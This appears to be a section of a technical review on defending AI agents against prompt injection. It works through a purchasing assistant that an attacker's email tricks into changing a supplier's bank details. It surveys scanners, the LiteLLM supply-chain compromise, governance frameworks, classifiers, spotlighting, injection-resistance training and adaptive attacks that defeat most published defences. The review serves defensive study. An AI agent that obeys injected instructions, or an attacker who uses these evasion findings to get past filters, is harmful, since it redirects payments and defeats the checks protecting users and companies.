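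The researchers then scanned 954 popular skills from skills.sh, and SkillSecurer flagged 168. Three reviewers examined 100 of the individual findings and confirmed 84 as weaknesses by majority vote. These appeared to come from carelessness rather than malice. One skill, for example, ran text from a web page as a command. To test whether such weaknesses could be exploited, the researchers attacked five flagged skills with six models each. The attack worked in 13 of the 30 combinations, but never with Sonnet 5.

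SkillSecurer also proposes corrections, which reduced successful attacks to three of 30. In one skill, the correction added a warning to the troubleshooting section, and two models carried out the attack without reaching it. An instruction in a skill protects the user only if the agent reads and follows it.

Scanning a skill this way costs about nine cents with Sonnet 5, so a company could easily scan each one before installing it. But the scanner examines a fixed copy, and a skill may later fetch a web page that has changed. An attacker could also write text to deceive the scanning model, and the planted attacks were not tuned to do this. Above all, the method can only find harmful text that exists before the agent starts work, so it misses attacks in supplier emails that arrive afterwards.

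### Dependency scanning and the LiteLLM compromise

Software composition analysis (SCA) works well for published flaws. For example, CVE-2025-6514, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, was a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run their own code. Once vulnerability databases listed it, an SCA tool could find it from the software's name and version, without any agent-specific analysis.

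Agent software has many security advisories. According to Help Net Security, OWASP counted 57 for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code, 15 for AutoGPT, 13 for Dify and 11 for Roo-Code. OpenClaw published over ten times as many as n8n in three and a half months. A high count may partly reflect how many people are looking for flaws. Frequent releases make the advisories harder to keep up with, since seven of the 53 projects in OWASP's survey ship updates at least daily.

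The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 was a harder case for SCA because it used a malicious release, not an accidental flaw. On 24 March an attacker uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public library of Python packages from which programmers install LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained a program that collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, while 1.82.7 took effect only when a program imported it.

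The attacker probably got in through the compromised security scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM's build process ran. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in that process. It did not pin the version of Trivy, it kept long-lived release passwords where build steps could read them, and it ran all the steps in one shared environment. The attacker used the stolen passwords to upload the packages directly to PyPI. The malicious code never entered LiteLLM's public source code, so a static analyser would not have found it there.

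Accounts of the attack differ on several points, including how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Help Net Security says three hours. PyPI (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

The number of downloads is less certain. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000, and Help Net Security gives nearly 47,000. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40% to 50% of these installations fetched the latest version. Over 152 minutes, that would be 103,000 to 129,000 installations of the malicious versions. The two lower figures may cover only part of that period. None of these figures measures the number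 of victims, since one company's automated builds can install a package many times a day.

Sources also disagree about the attacker. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* and Datadog Security Labs attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to Boost Security, the group had released a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March. Help Net Security blames hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot that supposedly came with the download and needed no human direction after launch. LiteLLM describes a credential stealer, which fits the TeamPCP account better. The claim that an AI system ran the attack by itself needs stronger evidence.

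SCA could not have warned anyone until the malicious version was noticed, because no database could list it before then. According to PyPI, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload. The next day, Schaumann (2026) circulated the full advisory on a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. From then on, SCA could help companies find which of their systems had installed the malicious versions and which passwords they needed to replace. The same limit on early warning applies to postmark-mcp, whose first fifteen versions contained nothing for a scanner to report.

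Simpler measures worked better. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components. Waiting a few days before installing any new release, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, would also have avoided both malicious versions. But it delays security fixes too, so a company needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

### Bills of materials for AI

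The manufacturer might not know that it uses LiteLLM, because several frameworks for building agents install it automatically. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, would let it find out in minutes. An AI bill of materials adds the models, their training data and the settings they run with.

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tested an AI bill of materials at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They designed a form with ten categories of information, from training data to limits on use. Many entries relied on claims by the model's publisher that nobody could check, and filling in the form by hand was too much work to repeat for many models. They then applied it to the laboratory's own AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They concluded that a bill of materials can list a system's parts but not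 show how they combine to create a vulnerability.

For example, a complete list of the purchasing assistant's parts would include the model, the mail tool and the tool for editing supplier records, none of which is alarming on its own. The danger is that the model reads strangers' emails and can also change suppliers' bank account details, and a list of parts doesn't show that the same model does both.

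In a third project, Nathanson and colleagues replaced many of the written answers with automatic tests. For a version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, their software blocked a file in a format that could run code when loaded. It also rejected a model file after they changed one byte, because the file's hash no longer matched. These protections are useful for a company that hosts its own model, but the tests cover only the model. The researchers left tool calls and connections to other systems for later work.

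Current standards for bills of materials have no fields for much of this evidence. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared their own fields with those in two standards. SPDX 3.0 covered a model's identity and evaluation results fairly well, while CycloneDX 1.6 had little overlap with their fields. A company that asks its suppliers for an AI bill of materials may therefore receive a valid document that omits most of the security tests.

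### What cloud posture tools compare

Vendors of cloud security posture management (CSPM) tools also sell extensions for AI, which cover model endpoints, document indexes and agent services. These extensions could report a model server that anyone on the internet can reach, an agent whose role gives it administrator rights, or a model service that keeps no logs.

These findings matter for several of the attacks above. Someone who resells access to exposed model servers needs an endpoint without a login. A CSPM rule can also check for the kind of over-broad permissions that let one agent poison another's memory on Amazon's AgentCore platform. Even when a CSPM tool can't detect an attack, it can limit the damage by prompting a company to remove permissions an agent never uses.

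A CSPM result depends only on the configuration and the rules:

result = f(configuration, rules)

No step of the bank-details attack changes the configuration. The service account keeps the same role throughout, so a scan gives the same result before and after the theft, and scanning every minute would not reveal the attack.

Some products compare the permissions an account holds with those it uses, and recommend removing the rest. The purchasing assistant uses all five of its permissions in ordinary work, so there are none to remove. The permission to edit bank accounts may also exist only inside the supplier database, not in the cloud settings that a CSPM tool reads. The tool would then show that the assistant can connect to the database, but not what it can change there.

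Agents that manage cloud systems are an exception. If an injection leads such an agent to make a private storage folder public, the configuration changes, and CSPM should report the open folder. It would not identify the injection, though, and might report the folder only after someone had copied the files.

The tests of ClawAudit, Agent Audit and SkillSecurer did not include any CSPM product, so the argument about posture tools is based on how they work rather than on measured detection rates. The closest published measurement is Agent Audit's result on ten MCP configuration flaws, from a small benchmark its developers built. A vendor's list of the settings its product checks does not show how many real problems the product finds or how many false alarms it raises.

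### The bank-details attack, tool by tool

In this example, the manufacturer has followed all the practices these tools check for. Its programmers used parameterised queries, its libraries have no published flaws, its tool descriptions are accurate, and its service account has only the five permissions it needs. The table shows what each tool reports at each step of the attack, where "Clear" means that it reports nothing.

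| Step | Static analysis (SAST) | Dependency scanning (SCA) | Skill and tool-description scanners | Cloud posture (CSPM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's email | Clear: the email did not exist when the scan ran | Clear: the mail library has no published flaw | Clear: the email is not part of a skill or tool description | Clear: the company granted access to the mailbox |
| Look up the unpaid order | Clear: the query is safe from SQL injection | Clear: the database library has no published flaw | Clear: the tool does what its description promises | Clear: the company granted read access to all orders |
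| Change the supplier's bank account | Clear, unless the company has written a rule that requires a confirmation step and the code lacks one | Clear: the attack changes no component | Clear: editing bank accounts is the tool's stated purpose | Clear: the permission is the same as before the attack |
| Prepare the payment | Clear: the code sends a correctly formed request | Clear: the attack changes no component | Clear: preparing payments is the tool's stated purpose | Clear: the attack changes no cloud setting |

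## What governance policies can and cannot control

The telephone rule, which requires a second employee to confirm any change of bank details, is the only part of the manufacturer's security programme that directly addresses the bank-details attack. One call to the packaging supplier would have exposed the fraud, but the assistant's edit tool does not enforce the rule.

### What a policy decides

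Before a company can protect an AI system, it must decide what the system may do and how much risk is acceptable. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* is a voluntary guide to these decisions. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes for each. For example, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems. The organisation also documents its risk tolerance and the purpose of each system, then decides whether to deploy the system.

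Suppose the manufacturer will tolerate €20,000 a year in fraud losses through its purchasing assistant. If attackers send 1,000 false invoices a year, 0.2% of them succeed and each success costs €18,400, the expected loss is

1,000 × 0.002 × €18,400 = €36,800.

That risk is too high, so the company has to respond. NIST's options are to mitigate the risk, transfer it (through insurance, for example), avoid it or accept it. The company could avoid this risk by removing the assistant's tool for editing supplier records. The company can't use a scanner to make that decision, because it depends on how much the purchasing department needs the tool.

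A policy can also require evidence before launch, such as the results of a test attack on the company's own prototype. It can assign the assistant an owner, so that an alert about it reaches someone with the authority to switch it off.

### Where a written rule stops

The manufacturer also has a rule that a finance employee must release every payment. The finance system enforces this one, because the assistant's service account can create a payment but cannot release it. If someone gave the account permission to release payments, the assistant would pay without approval, even if the policy still required it. Such a rule constrains an agent only if software checks each payment.

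The company could copy the telephone rule into the system prompt. The model would probably follow it more often than not, but the rule would be text in the same context as the attacker's email. The attacker could also claim in the email that finance had already made the call, and the model would have no independent way to check.

Enforcing a step doesn't guarantee that it works. In the bank-details attack, the finance employee may release the payment because the amount and account match the company's records. The software can confirm that somebody approved the payment, but not that they had the information to judge it. Whoever owns the rule should also decide what the approver sees, such as a warning that the account changed that morning.

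A policy also gives a company little control over other firms. The manufacturer can require its staff to approve every tool description, but the firm that provides the currency converter can change the description the next day. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang and colleagues argue that several promising defences, including new safeguards for MCP, depend on coordination between institutions, which current governance arrangements do not provide.

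### What the main frameworks require of a running system

NIST's framework covers AI systems in use as well as in design, but its requirements are general. It calls for monitoring without specifying what to monitor or what should happen to a suspicious tool call. It also calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. These mechanisms would help the manufacturer after someone had noticed the fraud.

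ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts 38 controls in the standard's main annex, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 requirements explained* says organisations implement the appropriate ones after an assessment. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, calls the standard "light on detail". NIST has matched its framework to clauses in the standard's final draft, so a company can probably use much of the same paperwork for both.

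Accredited auditors can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the certificate confirms that the company has a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about AI that controls physical equipment, and proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system to each audit finding. The manufacturer could therefore hold a valid certificate when its assistant changes the supplier's account.

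The EU AI Act is binding law, and its Article 15 is the only one of these provisions that requires the system itself to withstand attack. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk, but a recruiter's CV-scoring system, which an applicant might attack with hidden text, probably is.

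*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, says that measures against AI-specific attacks must cover data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks "where appropriate". The list does not name prompt injection, but hidden text in a CV could still count as an adversarial example, which the article describes as an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article's general duty of resilience is broader, but it concerns attackers who exploit "system vulnerabilities", and lawyers may disagree about whether that includes a model following text in a CV when the code has no flaw. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and say the provisions had received little attention.

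Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but the choice of benchmark could decide whether a system passes, because the same model can do much better on one prompt injection test than on another. Technical standards that would help are late, and the European Parliament and Council cited the delay as one reason for postponing the duties. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because it is not one of the EU's harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of legal compliance.

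Two other articles cover the period after launch. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign competent people to oversee them and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

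The table shows what each main clause requires. The ISO wording comes from *AI system operation and monitoring* and *AI system recording of event logs*, both by the consultancy AvISO.

| Provision | Wording | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure 2.4 | Functionality and behaviour "are monitored when in production" | Process |
| NIST, Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience "are evaluated and documented" | Process and document |
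| ISO/IEC 42001, operation (AvISO) | "system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support" | Process, which the company must document |
| ISO/IEC 42001, event logs (AvISO) | Logging "at the minimum when the AI system is in use" | Document |
| AI Act, Article 15, general duty | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" | Outcome |
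| AI Act, Article 15, AI-specific attacks | "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" | Process, where appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 72 | "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" | Process and document |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers "shall monitor the operation" and keep logs for at least six months | Process and document |

None of these clauses requires software to check a tool call before executing it, though a company could meet several of them that way. Technical baselines such as ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI, are more specific.

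### Audits of systems that keep changing

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Agent software changes much faster. Help Net Security reports that one project in OWASP's survey, trycua/cua, averaged a release every eight hours, which would mean about 1,095 releases between two annual audits. Few companies would install them all, but the purchasing assistant can also change without a new release. A developer can rewrite its system prompt in minutes, an MCP server can send a new tool description at the next connection, and the scaffolding saves new notes after every session. If the company rents its model, the provider may replace the model too. An auditor's findings may therefore be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves a month later.

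Auditors also usually examine only a sample. Suppose the manufacturer makes 400 changes to bank details a year, the assistant makes 40 of them without a telephone call, and the auditor checks 25 of the 400 at random. The sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the 40, so the audit would probably reveal that the assistant ignores the rule, though possibly a year late. If only one change lacked a call, the chance of finding it would be about 6%. Audits are therefore better at finding a control that never works than at catching a single theft.

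A company can also review the assistant whenever its prompt, tools or model change, instead of waiting for a scheduled date. NIST's framework lets the organisation decide how often to review and includes change management in its monitoring plans. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk rules generally cover a system already in use before the applicable deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A recruiter that starts using a CV-scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore stay outside Article 15, unless the system is intended for public authorities, whose systems must comply by August 2030.

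### Evidence on the gap between policy and enforcement

There is little good evidence of how often companies enforce their written AI rules in software. OWASP's 2026 report cites IBM data that 37% of organisations have a policy to detect shadow AI, which is AI that employees use without approval. Help Net Security's account of the report doesn't give the sample or method, and IBM sells AI governance software. The figure also counts policies, so it could overstate how many companies detect shadow AI.

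Mellafe Zuvic's audit of agent toolkits is more relevant, but it shows only that a company has to add its own checks on argument values, not how many companies do. A better survey would collect written rules from a sample of companies, try to break each rule in a test system and count how often software blocked the attempt. The manufacturer could test its own rule in an afternoon by asking a test copy of the assistant to change a bank account without a call.

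### Turning the telephone rule into a software check

To enforce the telephone rule, the company has to specify who it applies to, which action it covers, what must be true first, and what the software should do and record.

| Part | Written rule | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Purchasing employees | Every account that can edit supplier records, including the assistant's service account |
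| Action | Changing bank details | Any change to the bank account field, through a form, a tool or a bulk import |
| Condition | A second employee has telephoned the supplier | A finance employee other than the requester has recorded a call that confirmed this exact account number, using a telephone number at least 30 days old in the supplier record |
| Decision | Not stated | If the condition holds, allow the change; otherwise keep the old account, mark the change as pending and notify finance |
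| Log entry | Not stated | Time, requesting account and user, old and new account numbers, source of the new number, confirming employee and decision |

The 30-day requirement exists because the assistant can also edit contact details. Without it, an attacker could get the assistant to save a false telephone number, and the finance employee would then call the attacker. The assistant must also have no permission to create confirmation records, because a second injection could make it create one.

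With this check in place, the attacker's email could still deceive the model completely, but the tool call to edit the supplier record would only create a pending change. If the assistant then prepared the payment, the money would go to the packaging supplier's real account. The check has to run in ordinary software outside the model, like the other limits on a manipulated agent. It can confirm that an employee recorded a call, but not that the call took place.

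Human oversight needs the same kind of detail. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* states that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Some rules are too vague to enforce directly. NIST gives "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as an example of a system requirement, but no program can test that as written. The company would have to break it into narrower rules, such as never sending one supplier's prices to another.

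Supporters of governance frameworks can fairly reply that policy is needed to decide what the software should enforce. A programmer could set the waiting period for a new telephone number at 3 days or 90 days, and could allow or forbid the purchasing manager to skip the call for urgent invoices. These choices trade fraud losses against late payments, so someone responsible for both should make them. Otherwise the programmer will make them by default. The rule also needs an owner once it is running, because the check will sometimes delay a genuine invoice, and someone in purchasing will ask to have it switched off.

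## Filters and trained resistance to injected instructions

The telephone check protects the manufacturer even when an email has deceived the model, but nobody can write such a check for everything the purchasing assistant reads and does. Developers therefore also try to stop injections from working. They screen text with classifiers, mark untrusted content in the context, and train models to rank instructions by source. These methods can greatly reduce the success rate of known attacks, in some cases to nearly zero. Attackers who adapt their text to the defence usually succeed far more often.

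### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A classifier scores how closely a piece of text resembles an attack. The purchasing assistant's scaffolding could run one on each email and withhold any that scored above a threshold. It could run another on the model's replies and tool calls. Many classifiers are language models trained on harmless text and known injections, and they need little compute because they are small.

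A list of forbidden phrases is even cheaper, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. A trained classifier copes better with new wording, but it still uses only the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many injections that got past classifiers looked harmless. One read like a company policy on recording calendar changes. Similarly, a thief's notice that the packaging supplier has changed banks could match a genuine notice in everything but the account number. A classifier strict enough to block the thief's notice would probably block the genuine one too.

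False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier detects 95% of malicious inputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are malicious and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. The share of alerts that are correct is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

If the purchasing department received 500 emails a day, it would get about five false alarms a day and one real attack every 20 days. An employee could check five flagged emails a day, but after a hundred harmless ones they might not look closely at the next. Even if the classifier caught every attack, this would barely help, since only 1% of its alerts would be correct. For half its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless email in 10,000.

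Withholding flagged text automatically saves the employee's time, but the assistant may lose information it needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, a classifier called PromptGuard reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.29% to 10.29%. But it discarded the whole of any tool result it flagged, and the agent completed only 25.52% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 44.48% without the classifier. Someone who only wanted to delay a payment might put an obvious injection in an invoice so that the classifier discards the invoice.

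PIGuard had the best result of the classifiers in that test, with an attack success rate of 3.33%. Its effect on task completion is harder to judge. In He and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B completed slightly more tasks with PIGuard than without it when there was no attack. Nasr and colleagues found that PIGuard cut the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The two studies used different models and may have used different classifier settings, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own mail.

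### Marking untrusted content

Marking adds labels to the context to show the model which parts are data. For example, the scaffolding might put each email between tags and tell the model in the system prompt not to follow instructions inside them. Spotlighting is one such method. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. David C considers marking worthwhile because it makes injection harder, and Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside its Prompt Shields classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

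Spotlighting uses a few extra tokens and lowers some models' performance. Nasr and colleagues found that it barely changed the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's share from 57% to 39%.

In He and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, spotlighting lowered the average attack success rate only from 33.29% to 29.14%. Sandwiching lowered it to 17.10% and also helped the agent complete more of its users' tasks under attack. Spotlighting barely affected an attack that imitated the markers around chat messages, lowering its success rate from 46.19% to 45.71%.

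### Training models to rank instructions by source

To train a model to resist injected instructions, a developer creates examples in which a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the system prompt or the user's request. The developer then trains the model to respond as if the planted instruction were absent. This training changes the model's weights, so the scaffolding needs no extra step when the model is in use. A company that rents its model can't do this training itself, but it can choose a model whose developer has.

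Resisting injections requires more than learning to refuse. A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the request, but a purchasing assistant that finds an injection in an invoice should ignore it and still process the invoice. OpenAI reports that new training made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result does not show how well the model ignores instructions in an email.

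Training can also make a model less useful. In a study by He and colleagues, training Llama 3.1 8B to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour under attack reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%. The researchers suggest that this kind of training may teach a model to give up whenever data contains something that looks like a command.

The paper's own method, PIPETTE, trains the agent to check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also gives the model feedback on individual tokens, whereas simpler methods score only the final outcome. The table gives the paper's averages for the five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B.

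| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Spotlighting | 29.14% | 43.33% | 57.73% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

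Researchers can test a defence with a fixed attack, which stays the same for every defence, or with an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the defence being tested. The two kinds of test can give very different results.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, was an early demonstration of how poorly a test using existing attacks can measure an agent's resistance to a determined attacker. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent built on a now-obsolete version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to the benchmark's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also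 worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although the testers had developed them in only one.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

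The table shows their AgentDojo results for eight of the 12. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because Meta-SecAlign is itself a trained model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
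| Spotlighting | Marks content | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |
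| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |

They tested the other four on different benchmarks:

- RPO adds a specially optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases.
- Circuit Breakers trains the model to resist jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded in 100% of cases.
- StruQ trains the model to keep instructions and data apart. Attacks succeeded in every case.
- Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time, and the protected model then did the attacker's task about as well as an unprotected one.

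Their results for GPT-5 Mini show that a fixed test can mislead. With no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against the model, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who added any of these defences and ran only the fixed test would have seen no successful attacks and might have credited the defence for that result.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that marking adds no protection beyond what the model already has. But in their own tests on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Marking may therefore still help a model that is already fairly resistant, though this result comes from one model and 80 test cases.

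The attacking software had advantages that a real attacker may lack, but attacks have also succeeded with less feedback or fewer queries. The software could make up to 800 queries per case, and against classifiers it received the classifier's score after each attempt, which a thief emailing the purchasing department would not. People succeeded with less feedback in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios attempted by both, the software succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. More recent attacking software also needs fewer queries. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on AgentDojo of 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about ten queries per case.

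Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already reported similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50% against each.

### Why more training attacks produced a weaker agent

Developers often collect training examples by running attack software against their model and keeping every injection that works. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a more resistant agent. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

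The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of 40 tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. They repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, and the larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four settings.

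He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Training rewards an attack tool for successful attacks, so once the tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it keeps using it. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of the same few tricks may learn to resist those tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

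To check this explanation, the researchers used language models to sort the injections by strategy, then measured how well each collection's strategies accounted for attacks it did not contain. This coverage stopped improving early for both tools. They then built a third tool that earned an extra reward for working injections with a new strategy. It produced the largest collection on Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 injections, and the most resistant agent in all four settings, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

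The evidence for the headline result is weaker than the evidence for the explanation. The figures of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and in the other three settings the two agents differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. Both agents were trained, so the comparison does not show that training made a model worse than no training. Still, a vendor's claim to have trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks means little unless the vendor also says how many different strategies those attacks used.

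### What newer models and training achieve

He and colleagues also tested PIPETTE against two attack programs that could revise an injection up to about 250 times. With PIPETTE, the attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks on three models. OpenAI had already trained one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, to follow its ranking of instructions. Without PIPETTE, the two programs succeeded against that model in 50% and 92.5% of the tasks, so the built-in ranking gave little protection against a persistent attacker.

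PIPETTE would probably do worse against a stronger attacker. The attack programs had no information about how PIPETTE works, and they used a small model to write the injections. In the same test, the most successful attack on a version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded in only 12.5% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues, who used a much stronger attacking model, had reached 96% against a larger version. The target models and tasks also differed, but the gap is still a reason not to treat PIPETTE's 10% as an upper limit.

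Among commercial models, Opus 5 has the best published result (2.0% within 15 attempts). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* also notes that attacks based on mathematical optimisation work less well on larger and more recent models, though it counts human testers among the attackers who still succeed. Companies using less resistant models have a further problem because, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks developed against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around.

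A low rate for one attempt can still add up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 showed. If attempts against Opus 5 were independent, its single-attempt success rate of 0.2% would imply a rate of about 3% within 15 attempts, slightly above the measured figure. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each and saw the average success rate rise from 57% to 80%, much less than independence would predict, because some tasks were far harder to hijack than others.

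Resistance to injected instructions also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Opus 5. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

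### Filters as a way to raise attackers' costs

Filters can be useful without stopping every attack. Nasr and colleagues defeated all the classifiers they tested, but still call them useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Most of the injections Google found on the public web were attacks of this kind. A filter that blocks stock phrases would catch many of them at little expense.

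Filters can also make a skilled attacker work harder. In Nasr and colleagues' test, the attacking software needed a median of 13 queries to find an injection that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, counting only the cases where it eventually succeeded. The median rose to 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. PromptGuard added little protection, but it lowered the task completion rate by only about two percentage points. PIGuard cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, which a busy purchasing department would probably not accept.

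Suppose an injection has a 1% chance of deceiving the purchasing assistant, and a filter blocks 80% of the injections that would otherwise work. The attacker's chance of success falls to 0.2% per email. The expected number of emails needed for the first success rises from 100 to 500, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls from 63% to 18%. Repeated attempts also make the filter's alerts more informative, because a single flagged email is probably a false alarm, but twenty from the same sender in a week are much less likely to be false alarms.

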